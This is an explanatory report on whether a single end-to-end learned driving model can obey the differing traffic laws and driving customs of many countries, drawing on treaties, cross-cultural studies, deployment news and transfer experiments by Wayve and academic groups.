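# Whether One Learned Driving Model Can Follow the Traffic Laws and Driving Customs of Many Countries

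## Learned driving models and national traffic rules

A learned driving model is a neural network that turns data from a car's cameras and other sensors into a path for the car to follow. Several companies now run such models in more than one country, or plan to, and the traffic laws of those countries differ. The rules for turning right at a red light, for example, vary even between places where the junctions may look much the same. In most of the United States, a driver may turn after a full stop if the way is clear and no sign forbids it. In New York City, the driver must wait for green unless a sign allows the turn. In Germany, the driver may turn on red after a full stop at junctions where a small sign with a green arrow hangs beside the light. In Britain, turning on red is illegal, and because traffic keeps left, a right turn also crosses the oncoming lane.

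A driving policy is the function that turns what a car senses into what it does next. A jurisdiction is a territory with its own traffic law, such as a country, a state or a city like New York. A driving custom is an unwritten local expectation about how to drive. It may fill a gap in the law, be tolerated by it or break it. For example, British drivers often flash their headlights to let another car go first, although the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, reserves flashing for alerting other road users to the driver's presence.

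### Modular systems and end-to-end models

For many years most developers split driving into parts. Perception software found the lanes, vehicles, people and traffic lights in the sensor data. A detailed map, made in advance, supplied lane positions and speed limits. A planner chose a path, and a controller turned that path into steering and braking. Engineers wrote much of this code by hand, including special cases such as passing a double-parked car.

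In a modular system of this kind, a national rule is written in a specific part of the code. The planner contains a condition that makes the car stop at a red light before turning right, then go if the way is clear. An engineer preparing the car for Germany can change that condition to also require a green arrow, test it at junctions of that type, and leave the rest of the program alone. The drawback is that the system needs a large amount of code, and it is hard to write a condition for every situation that can arise on the road.

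An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one network, which the developer trains as a whole. Its inputs are recent camera images, sometimes radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), the car's own speed, and a route instruction such as "right at the next junction". Its output is usually a planned path, a series of positions for the next few seconds, which a simple controller follows. The network computes this output using a very large number of weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. No single weight encodes the rule about red lights. Tesla moved its system for city streets to this design in version 12, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with one network, according to its release notes.

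Alex Kendall, who founded the British company Wayve in 2017 and runs it, argued for this design in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. The argument is partly economic. Wayve supplies many car manufacturers, and a separate network for each application would overload the company, whereas one large model spreads the cost over all of them. The same reasoning favours one model for many countries. Kendall also grants that the contrast with older systems has softened, since every serious developer now uses deep learning somewhere. Kendall describes what remains of the older design as a set of learned components that are connected by hand-built interfaces and rely heavily on detailed maps.

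People in the industry objected for years that end-to-end systems were unsafe and impossible to interpret. Kendall answers that the tools for examining networks have improved, and that it is naive to expect to "point to a single line of code" behind an outcome in a complex intelligent machine. This partly answers the objection about interpretability, but it is less help to an engineer who has to change one behaviour in one country and leave everything else as it was. The engineer can add recordings and retrain, but retraining shifts weights that also govern behaviour elsewhere, so the whole model needs testing again. Kendall doubts that putting hand-written constraints around a learned network is a good compromise, because such hybrids often combine the faults of both designs or merely add cost and complexity.

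### How training shapes the policy

Much of a learned driving model's skill comes from imitation learning. The developer collects recordings of people driving and splits them into pairs, each with an observation *o* (the images, speed and route at one moment) and the path *a* that the driver then took. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its output π(*o*) comes close to *a* across the collection, for instance by minimising the average squared distance ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖². The network learns to stop at red lights because the people in the recordings did, without anyone writing a rule for it.

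Recordings from several countries can show drivers acting differently in the same situation. Suppose that 1,000 recordings show the same view of a red light and a clear road, on a route that turns right. In 600, from places that allow the turn, the car is moving at 4 metres per second a few moments later. In the other 400, from places that forbid it, the car is standing still. The output with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 2.4 metres per second, which no driver chose and which would take the car through the red light even where that is illegal. Developers can avoid this averaging by having the network assign a probability to each of several paths. It would then give 60% to going and 40% to waiting, and a car that always took the likelier path would break the law at every such light in the places that forbid the turn. More recordings in the same proportions would not help,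 because the model must be given information that distinguishes the two groups of places, either in the picture (a sign, a road marking, the side of the road on which traffic moves) or from another source.

A model trained by imitation also learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. Human drivers seldom drift halfway out of a lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. If a model errs with a small probability ε at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps in a drive of *T* steps is roughly ε*T*²/2. At ten decisions a second and with ε = 0.0001, that is about 18 bad steps in one minute of driving (*T* = 600). If the model recovered after each bad step, the expected number would be 0.06.

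Developers can address this with reinforcement learning in simulation. The model drives in a simulated world that responds to its actions, and training strengthens the choices that lead to a higher total reward. Developers define the reward, typically adding to it for progress along the route and subtracting for collisions, harsh braking or broken rules. The simulator can itself be a neural network, a "world model" that predicts what the sensors would record next. Kendall recounts in the Sequoia Capital interview that Wayve's first world model, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and produced road images of 30 by 3 pixels, and that the company used it to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning. Its successor, GAIA, generates the views of several cameras at once. Kendall credits world models with behaviour that nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a turn with a blocked view until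 the cameras cover the road, though this is the company's account of its own product. He adds that simulated data recombine real recordings and cannot replace them, so a custom missing from the recordings will not appear in the simulation unless developers add it.

Training with a reward again requires a person to write down the law, which differs between countries. Penalizing the model whenever it crosses the stop line on red would train it not to make a turn that is lawful in Texas, but without the penalty it may keep turning on red in London, where that is an offence. The reward therefore has to vary by place, and the model needs some way to distinguish one place from another.

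### Who has to obey the law

Who must obey a traffic rule depends partly on how automated the car is. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while a human supervises at all times and stays responsible. If a Level 2 car turns on red in a city that forbids it, the person behind the wheel commits the offence. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system drives without human supervision under stated conditions, such as on a certain type of road or in a certain district. The duty to obey then passes to whoever the jurisdiction names, which may be the manufacturer, the operator or the vehicle's keeper.

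The same software can fall on either side of this line. On 3 September 2026 Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in London in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars. Wayve (2026) described the rides as "supervised autonomous" and available anywhere in the city except the airports. The cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, the British category for minicabs. Popa (2026) points out in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that these licences require a human driver by law. Britain had opened a separate route to driverless services in May, but Wayve did not use it for this launch.

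Under that route, the Vehicle Certification Agency must list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in the area where it will operate, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency must issue a permit, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* that no operator had completed any of these steps by late August. *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Uber's head of autonomous mobility as saying that the process "is still playing out".

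A supervised test drive may be free of traffic offences only because the safety driver intervened. The number of cities or kilometres a company has covered under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the model obeys traffic law, unless the company also reports how often the safety driver stepped in and why.

### Where learned systems drive in December 2026

Tesla's system is driver assistance and requires constant supervision. Twelve of the European Union's 27 member states had approved it by late November, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in Claims Journal, reports that a vote on approval for the whole bloc is due on 15 December and that France, long a critic, now says it will vote in favour. It also reports that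 Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China on 4 December.

Wayve has gone furthest in describing its product as one model for every country. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports supervised drives in 90 cities on three continents with a single model and no region-specific code. Wayve's public service is much smaller. Popa put it at 15 licensed cars in London, and News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reports that a trial in Tokyo is planned for the end of 2026.

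Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States, the only country where it has offered public rides so far. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counted 14 cities with the service on 1 September, and Waymo added Las Vegas two weeks later. Robinson (2026) reported in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* that the company temporarily stopped driverless trips on American motorways in November after a series of incidents. Waymo is still preparing to launch abroad. It had planned to start commercial service in London in September but had not received a permit by the end of the month. Service in Tokyo, where its cars first drove in left-hand traffic, is due in 2027, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, and service in Munich is due the same year. Waymo still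 maps each city before carrying passengers there, a practice kept from the older design. It spent months mapping Las Vegas, and AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the same first step for Munich, along with tests with specialist drivers at the wheel.

The Chinese companies have spread to more countries, but with few vehicles outside China. The fullest count is in a June report by the same agency, Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026). Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, had roughly 3,000 taxis, about as many as Waymo. It operated in 27 Chinese cities and Dubai, with a trial planned in London and a pilot project in eastern Switzerland. Pony.ai had 1,700 vehicles, about ten of which had been running in Zagreb since April, and was preparing a test in Luxembourg. WeRide, with about 1,000 vehicles, had announced a test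 in Madrid. Uber intended to use technology from a fourth company, Momenta, in Munich. European rules at the time required a safety driver on board, and in October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that Europe still had no fully driverless passenger service.

Fleet counts do not show whether a company uses the same network in every country. It could train a separate version for each market or use one network with local settings, and passengers would not notice the difference. A good safety record in one country also does not guarantee a good record in another. Waymo says its system is involved in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same distance. The London Assembly Transport Committee examined operators' safety claims of this kind, noted that they rest on studies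 in American cities, and was not convinced they would hold in London.

Three questions therefore remain open for a model meant to drive in Houston, Munich and London. The first is whether it can learn from recordings that similar junctions call for different actions. The second is whether its developers can specify which rules apply, without retraining it, when the car crosses a border or a parliament changes the law. The third is whether anyone can verify that it follows those rules, since they are not written in code that can be inspected.

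## How traffic laws and driving customs differ

Traffic laws are more alike than the red-light example suggests. Almost everywhere, drivers must stop at red, keep to one side of the road and give way to traffic on a priority road. Much of this similarity comes from two international treaties, which also leave many decisions to each country. No treaty covers driving customs, and there is much less evidence about them.

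### The Geneva and Vienna conventions

*Convention on Road Traffic* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1958) is the British edition of the older treaty, which governments agreed in Geneva in 1949 to make international road traffic easier and safer. Its short chapter of driving rules requires all traffic in a country to keep to the same side of the road, but each country chooses the side. Drivers must keep their speed under control, though the treaty sets no limit. A country may opt out of the annex on priority at junctions without signs, and domestic law still governs anything the treaty does not cover.

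The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), in force since 1977, goes into far more detail, covering overtaking, junctions, motorways, pedestrian crossings, lights and horns. A country that joins must make its own rules of the road conform "in substance" to the convention. It may add compatible rules, must set its own speed limits, and need not punish breaches of the rules it adopts. Some articles set only a minimum. For example, drivers must approach a pedestrian crossing without lights slowly enough not to endanger anyone who is crossing or about to cross, and must stop if necessary. A country may require them to stop whenever anyone is crossing or about to cross.

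In April 2026 the status page for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) listed 91 parties, including most European countries, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Britain ratified it only in 2018. The United States, China, Japan, India, Australia and Canada are not on the list, so the treaty does not bind several of the largest markets for learned driving. Members can also exempt themselves from parts of it. Finland reserved the right to require drivers emerging from a path or private property to give way to pedestrians as well as vehicles. Norway declared that it is not bound by several articles, including the one that requires national rules to conform to the treaty. To learn what a country requires, a developer therefore has to consult its national law, and often state or city law as well.

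### Legal differences and what they require of a model

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), a set of test questions about driving in six countries, identifies 13 kinds of traffic situation in which national rules differ. The list draws on earlier research and Wikipedia's pages about traffic law, and it includes differences in what is legal, how strictly rules are enforced and how roads are laid out. It is also useful for developers to ask what a driving model would have to do differently in each case.

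**Side of the road.** The rules for driving on the left mostly mirror those for driving on the right. The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* defines "direction of traffic" as right or left, depending on domestic law, and requires drivers to overtake on the opposite side, so the same text works in France and Britain. But a developer can't train a car for Britain just by flipping French recordings left to right, because flipping also reverses the words and numbers on signs, and some rules have no mirror image. For example, the convention requires drivers to give way to vehicles from the right where traffic keeps right, but lets countries that drive on the left set their own priority rules. Brazil considers the switch hard enough for people that it requires anyone with a licence from a country that drives on the left to pass a road test before driving there.

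Rules on turning on red also differ among Asian countries. According to Ma and colleagues, a right turn on red is generally illegal in Japan and Singapore but legal under most conditions in China. Because traffic keeps left in Japan and Singapore, the equivalent of the American manoeuvre there is a left turn on red, which Singapore allows only at junctions with a sign permitting it. A model that mirrored the American rule would also turn left on red at Singapore junctions without the sign.

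A permission is easier to handle than a duty because a driver does not have to use it. A car that always waits for green breaks no law in Texas or in London, though it may annoy the drivers behind. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a logic for engineers who adapt a car to a new country. It scores each rule by legal force, from 1 for something the law permits to 4 for something it requires or forbids. The British ban on turning at red scores 4 and the American permission scores 1. If the engineer ranks rules by legal force, the ban takes priority, and a British car taken to America still waits for green. Similarly, Britain recommends daytime headlights in poor visibility and some American states require them, so a car with its lights on satisfies both. No compromise is possible on which side of the road to use,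 because both countries' rules score 4 and contradict each other. A developer who accepts some excess caution can therefore ignore certain legal differences, but for others the car must identify where it is.

**Default priority.** Many junctions have no signs or lights, and drivers there rely on a default rule such as the Vienna convention's priority to the right. On a German residential street, a driver going straight ahead must stop for a car coming out of a narrow side street on the right. Under Britain's Highway Code, nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads. This difference is awkward for a learned model because the German rule applies where there are no signs to detect. Stopping as a precaution also helps less than at a red light, because if the car stops for someone who is obliged to stop for it, both may wait, or both may set off together.

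Countries can use different signs for the same rule. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle that points downwards, with the Japanese word for "stop" in white, while most other countries use a red octagon. In Europe a downward-pointing triangle with a red border means "give way", so a network trained only on European roads might slow down and roll through a Japanese junction where the law requires a full stop. Members of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) use uniform signs, signals and markings, according to LegaCarta's summary, but Japan has not joined it. This is probably among the simplest legal differences to learn, because the rule is the same and the model only needs enough pictures of the local sign.

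A model may have no experience of a duty that exists in only a few jurisdictions. On German motorways, as soon as traffic slows to walking pace, drivers in the left lane must move left and everyone else must move right, which opens a corridor for emergency vehicles before any siren is audible. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the American rule, under which everyone pulls over to the right. A car following the American rule in the left lane of a German motorway would steer into the corridor. In the United States, drivers in both directions must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, even if their own lane is clear.

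Melbourne has an even more local example, the hook turn. At signed junctions in the city centre, a driver turning right pulls to the left, moves forward into the junction and waits until the lights on the cross street turn green. This keeps turning cars off the tram tracks in the middle of the road. Drivers elsewhere make this turn from the centre of the road, so a model trained on recordings from Sydney would learn to do the opposite of a hook turn. The Vienna convention, which Australia has not joined, allows a two-stage turn of this kind only for cycles and mopeds.

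Countries set different speed limits and minimum distances. These numbers are easy to store as settings, but a camera cannot always detect them. A round sign with the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour (80 kilometres per hour) in Britain. Default limits apply without a sign on each street. A study by Loyola and others found that on roads without obvious signs, drivers in the Netherlands assumed significantly lower limits than drivers in Britain and Australia. Some rules have a number in one country and none in another. British drivers should keep a two-second gap, whereas the American rules that Yu and colleagues compared with this British rule require only a "safe" distance.

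### Driving customs

Driving customs are not written into law, so a developer cannot look them up in a statute. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compiles reports of driving habits in more than 20 countries from research papers, blogs and local experts. Comparing its tables with the Vienna convention shows how much practice can vary under the same written rule.

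Germany and Hungary are both members of the convention, but their drivers use headlight flashes differently. The convention allows drivers to flash their lights only as a warning, either to avoid an accident or to tell the driver ahead that they are about to overtake. In Germany, according to Dong and colleagues, two flashes mean that a driver intends to overtake or change lanes. In Hungary, they mean thanks or an offer to let someone else go first. A car that learned the Hungarian meaning and then pulled out in front of a flashing driver on a German motorway could cause a crash.

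Horn use varies in a similar way. The convention allows drivers to honk only to prevent an accident or, outside built-up areas, to warn another driver before overtaking. Although all these countries belong to the convention, honking is very uncommon in Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia and very common in Italy, Greece, Thailand and Vietnam, where it also has a social function. A honk is therefore much stronger evidence of danger in Germany than in Vietnam.

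These tables are more useful as a list of things to check than as measurements. Much of the material on horns in India, Thailand and Egypt comes from travel articles and blogs, and "very common" is an impression not based on any count. The table on "double flashing" seems to mix headlights with hazard lights. Its entry for Japan lists two flashes as thanks or apology, which fits how Japanese drivers use hazard lights. Its British entry omits the headlight flash that invites another driver to go first. Dong and colleagues found very few scientific comparisons of light signals and gestures, and note that most existing studies use questionnaires or simulators.

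Ehrhardt and others compared motorway slip roads in Germany and Britain, where the law in both countries requires the joining driver to give way. In Britain, people mainly expect the joining car to speed up, while in Germany slowing down is clearly preferred. Dong and colleagues report that drivers on main roads in China, even though they have priority, commonly slow down to let others merge, a courtesy they describe as rare in North America.

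Drivers also differ in whether they yield to pedestrians who have legal priority. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* cites studies in which many drivers failed to yield at marked crossings, especially to small groups, and some accelerated to discourage people from stepping out. The review *eHMI* describes German drivers as very willing to yield where pedestrians have priority, while pedestrians in China prefer to wait until the car has stopped because they do not trust it to stop. If a car slows down to let a pedestrian cross, the pedestrian may therefore start walking in Germany but keep waiting in China.

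### Measured differences between countries

Researchers can measure a custom more precisely by giving people in two countries the same task. One such task tests gap acceptance, which is how long a gap between two cars has to be before a person will cross or pull out. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) reports a virtual reality experiment with participants in both countries. Each participant completed 30 trials, crossing a street alongside one to three simulated pedestrians. The leader of the simulated group took either a risky gap of 4 seconds or a safe one of 6.5 seconds.

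Participants in Japan let more gaps in traffic pass, waited longer and chose larger gaps than participants in Germany, although they walked slightly faster and so needed less time to cross. The German participants accepted gaps of about 5.9 seconds after waiting 5 seconds and about 6.2 seconds after waiting 25. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in the extra 0.3 seconds. The increase may be simply because cautious people both wait longer and choose larger gaps. In both countries, people who had already let a large gap pass tended to accept a smaller one.

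In a similar experiment, *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) compared Spanish and Australian participants in a simulated scene with one approaching automated car and four other pedestrians. The Spanish participants took more risks and sometimes followed the group into the road even when the car did not yield. The Australians waited for a clear sign that the car was going to stop. Experiments of this kind make a fair comparison because everyone sees the same street, but participants wearing a headset are in no danger from the car, so the differences may be larger or smaller on a real street.

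*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares highway recordings from Germany (about 44,000 kilometres of driving), China (about 6,500) and the United States (about 5,000). German cars mostly travelled at 54 to 162 kilometres per hour, while speeds in China and the United States were concentrated below 90. About 32% of the Chinese vehicle tracks and 29% of the American ones included a lane change. The time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed, was most often around 12 or 30 seconds in China and 17 or 35 seconds in the United States.

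Lu and colleagues interpret these figures as differences in driving culture, but much of the contrast probably has other causes. The slowest third of the Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second (about 8 kilometres per hour) and the slowest third of the Americans 3.1 (about 11), which on a highway means a traffic jam. The law also contributes, since many stretches of German motorway have no speed limit, and the researchers left traffic regulations and road design out of their analysis. The share of tracks with a lane change depends on how long a stretch of road the camera covers, and the equipment also differed, with drones filming the German traffic and cameras on buildings recording the American traffic. A model trained on these data to drive like a local might instead learn how people drive in congestion.

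Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, designed their recordings to separate custom from law. They filmed one roundabout each in the United States, Germany and China, all with the same rule that entering cars must yield to cars already inside. They also filmed lane merges in Germany and China where drivers take turns and heavy traffic moves at similar speeds. Because the written rule is the same, it cannot explain differences in behaviour between the sites, but with only one roundabout per country, the shape of the junction or the time of day still might. The recordings also include drivers who break the rules, such as one who pushed into a busy roundabout with seven entrances and forced a car with priority to stop. The researchers observed that drivers with priority there mostly expect this and are ready to react.

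Questionnaires cover more countries but rely on what drivers are willing to admit. In a survey of drivers in 32 countries cited by Dong and colleagues, more than 55% of respondents in North America and Europe reported speeding, a higher share than in Asia, Oceania and Africa. The difference may partly reflect how embarrassed people in each region are to admit speeding.

### Differences within a country

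National averages also hide differences between types of road. In another survey that Dong and colleagues cite, Swedish drivers reported ignoring speed limits less often than Turkish drivers on residential roads, but more often on motorways. A model that learned a single rate of compliance with speed limits for each country would be wrong on one type of road or the other.

Customs also change from city to city. Dong and colleagues describe drivers in New York City as quick to start when the light turns green and to honk at anyone who hesitates. In rural Vermont, a few hours' drive away, drivers pause before they go and rarely honk. These descriptions are also impressions, but they concern the first second or two after the light changes, when following a custom from another American city can cause a collision. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often turns as soon as the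 light changes, and oncoming drivers let that car through. Pennsylvania law gives the oncoming drivers priority, so this "Pittsburgh left" is illegal.

An automated car need not copy the manoeuvre, but it has to allow for other drivers making it. Pausing briefly at a green light avoids a crash in Pittsburgh, passes unnoticed in Vermont and annoys the driver behind in Manhattan. A model cannot predict these differences from the label "United States" alone. State and city boundaries determine which law applies, but customs extend across them, so a model has to learn customs from local recordings or from the behaviour of the drivers around it.

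## What a model learns from several countries' driving

Conflicting recordings mislead a network less when the scenes reveal the country more clearly. A short calculation shows the size of the effect.

### Learning from conflicting examples

If the network assigns a probability to each possible action, that probability settles, with enough recordings, at the action's share of the training examples that look the same. The examples come from different jurisdictions, so the share is a weighted average:

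P(*a* | *s*) = Σⱼ P(*j* | *s*) × P(*a* | *s*, *j*)

In this formula, *s* is the scene as the network receives it, *a* is an action such as turning on red, and the sum runs over all jurisdictions *j*. P(*j* | *s*) is the probability that a scene with this appearance comes from jurisdiction *j*, and P(*a* | *s*, *j*) is the rate at which drivers there take the action in such a scene.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of the recorded scenes in which a driver wants to turn at a red light come from places where drivers turn on red 80% of the time, and 40% come from places where nobody does. If the model can't tell these places apart from the scenes, it will turn on red in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 48% of cases everywhere. The car will then turn less often than local drivers where the law allows it, and will break the law at almost half of these red lights in the other places.

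Visual cues reduce the problem but don't remove it. The side of the road, the lettering on signs or the shape of the traffic lights might raise the probability that turning is banned to 95%. The model would still turn in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of cases. A taxi that reached 25 such lights a day would turn illegally about once a day.

A cue must be strong to have even this effect. Without it, the odds that a scene comes from a place with a ban are 40 to 60. To raise them to 95 to 5, the cue must be 28.5 times as common in places with a ban as in places without one. If the developer added American recordings until 90% of the scenes came from places that allow the turn, the same cue would leave a 24% chance that turning is allowed, and the model would turn 19% of the time instead of 4%. More data from one country can therefore make a model break the law more often in another. This problem does not arise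 with a cue that appears only on one side of the legal boundary, and left-hand traffic is close to such a cue. The problem is more likely where the boundary is hard to see, such as the one between New York City and its suburbs.

The calculation assumes that the network is large enough, and the recordings numerous enough, for the network's probabilities to match the real shares. It counts each red light as one decision. It also assumes that the scenes the car meets resemble those in the training set, and that the developer has not changed the behaviour afterwards, for instance by reinforcement learning. Finally, it assumes that drivers always obey the ban. If 2% of them turn anyway, the model's rate in the 95% case rises from 4% to about 6%. The formula uses only rates of behaviour, so a ban that a few drivers break has the same effect on the network as a permission that few drivers use.

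The outcome changes if the car always takes the most likely action instead of choosing at random according to the probabilities. With a 48% probability of turning, the car never turns, so it obeys the law everywhere but also waits at every red light in Texas. If drivers in the permissive places turned 90% of the time instead of 80%, the probability would be 54%, and the car would turn at every light, including those where turning is illegal. The switch comes when those drivers turn 83% of the time, a threshold unrelated to the law in the places that forbid the turn. With the stronger visual cue, the remaining 4% chance of turning disappears and the car always waits. Taking the most likely action therefore removes occasional offences where the cues are good, but makes the car commit the offence every time where they are misleading, as at a New York City junction that looks like one in New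 Jersey.

A network trained by imitation can learn to identify the country from cues that have no legal relevance. If a company recorded all its British driving from one type of car and all its American driving from another, the shape of the bonnet at the bottom of the image would identify the country perfectly. A network that relied on this cue could then apply American habits when the company shipped the American car to Britain. Using each type of car in both countries guards against this, as does giving the network its location as an input.

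### Wayve's results in new countries

Countries' traffic laws and customs don't conflict in most moments of driving. Drivers everywhere follow the curve of the road and brake for the car ahead, so recordings from one country can improve a model's ability to do these things in another. Wayve has published more about this transfer than any other company discussed here, though it gives most of its results as ratios.

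Wayve expanded into the United States in October 2024. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company first tested its model there without any training on right-hand traffic, and the model performed worse than in Britain. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after 500 hours, which Wayve collected over eight weeks. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, described performance after 500 hours as "approaching" the British level in cities and on highways. EV Magazine and UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, treated it as equal to the British level.

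Wayve also compared mixtures of training data. James reports that models trained on British, American and German recordings improved more in every region than models trained on local data alone. EV Magazine reproduces a chart in which models trained on British and American data had a lower loss than the comparison models in all regions, including Germany, even though they had no German data. Loss is the error that training reduces, so in imitation learning a lower loss means that the model better predicts what human drivers do, including those who break the law.

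Before any training on German recordings, the model performed three times as well in Germany as it had at the start in the United States. Wayve attributes this to more varied training data. Another explanation is that Germany, like the United States, drives on the right, so the model had already adapted to the hardest change. One comparison is not enough to separate these explanations. The next large market was Japan, where traffic keeps left as in Britain. UKTN reported in October 2025 that the car completed its first drives there on the first day, and that a month of local data doubled its performance on an internal Wayve metric.

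*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) supports the claim about mixed data. Jaiswal trained world models on driving scenarios and measured their "surprise", a score for how poorly they predicted what came next, on held-out scenarios from Miami and Austin. With 63,000 training scenarios, average surprise was 0.228 for a geographically mixed set and 0.273 for a set from nuPlan alone, recorded in Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. A set of 200,000 scenarios from Argoverse 2, the American dataset that also supplied the test scenarios, gave 0.264, so the mixed set did better with less than a third as many scenarios. The models did not drive, however, and predicting traffic well does not show that a car using the model would obey the law.

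Wayve's figures are harder to interpret because each is relative to an undisclosed starting point. If the metric were the distance between interventions by the safety driver, a fortyfold improvement could mean going from 1 kilometre to 40, or from 50 to 2,000. Only the second would suggest that the car needs little help.

Legal compliance is the largest gap in the evidence. Wayve told the press that its model had adapted to American traffic laws and had learned to turn right on red, handle four-way stops and merge from short on-ramps. EV Magazine reports that pass rates in test scenarios for such behaviours rose significantly as the American data grew from 10 hours to 500. The coverage does not define a pass, count traffic offences or give separate results for junctions where turning on red is illegal. Those separate results matter because a car that stopped at every red light and then turned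 would pass any scenario where the turn is legal, but would break the law in New York City and at any junction where a sign forbids the turn.

### One model in 90 cities

The tour of 90 cities tested a different kind of transfer, in which Wayve did not retrain the model between cities or fine-tune it for any region. The company logged more than 10,000 hours of driving on the tour in 2025, an average of about 110 hours per city. Half of the total was in dense urban areas.

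The model had trained on at least some data from most of these places. Wayve's own cars had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and other fleets had contributed more. Its test cars had never driven autonomously in about 56 of the cities (62%). The company had a little data from partners for 47% of all the cities and no data for about 13 (14%).

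Training data can omit a city but still include other places in the same country. Wayve's presentation slides give Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities missing from the training data. Minato is presumably the central Tokyo ward, since the tour also counted neighboring Chiyoda as a stop. If so, the model had already learned from Japanese signs, left-hand traffic and drivers elsewhere in Tokyo, and driving in Minato tested whether it could handle new streets under rules it had already encountered.

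The tour later grew to more than 500 cities. A February 2026 release on the website of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, calls the driving in all of them "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning for each city. The term usually has a stricter meaning, that no training data came from the place. According to Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*, 219 of the cities meet that stricter standard. The training data came from over 70 countries, so probably few of the 219 were in a country new to the model. An unsigned online summary, kvynlim (2026), in *Wayve*, says the model on the longer tour received the country and the driving side as inputs. If so, it did not have to infer them from the scene.

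In its account of the first 90 cities, Wayve did not publish how often safety drivers intervened, how many traffic offences the car committed, or how results differed between cities with and without data. The tour shows that one set of weights can produce usable driving on many kinds of road, from Alpine hairpins to the back streets of Yokohama. It does not show whether the car gave way to the right at an unsigned junction in Stuttgart without a safety driver intervening.

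### From Boston to Singapore

*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of figures that Wayve did not publish, but for much smaller models. The study used nuScenes, a public dataset of short recorded drives in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. The training data included 2.1 hours of driving from Boston and 1.7 hours from Singapore, and the test data included about 25 minutes from each city.

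Their planner, called LAW, converts camera images into a path for the next three seconds. During training it also learns to predict how its internal summary of the scene will change as the car moves. The test is "open-loop", meaning that the model plans from recorded images but no car carries out the plan. The researchers measured how far the planned path lay from the one the human driver took, and how often a car following the planned path would have hit something.

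| Trained in | Tested in | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |
| Both cities | Both cities | 0.69 m | 0.22% |

These results are for a version of LAW whose image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from pictures, had first learned to classify labelled photographs. Moving the Boston model to Singapore multiplied the path error by almost ten and the collision rate by about nineteen. An error of 5.86 metres is more than the width of a traffic lane, but the model may not have planned to drive on the wrong side, because a plan that follows the correct lane at the wrong speed can miss by as much.

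Moving from Singapore to Boston did far less damage, raising the path error by 28% and the collision rate by 7%. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that models trained on right-hand traffic learn driving patterns that do not fit Singapore. But a Singapore model should have the same trouble in Boston, so the side of the road cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern also reversed with a larger encoder, I-JEPA, as the path error rose about sixfold from Boston to Singapore and almost eightfold the other way. This encoder had learned from unlabelled photographs, and the researchers adjusted it further during driver training. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

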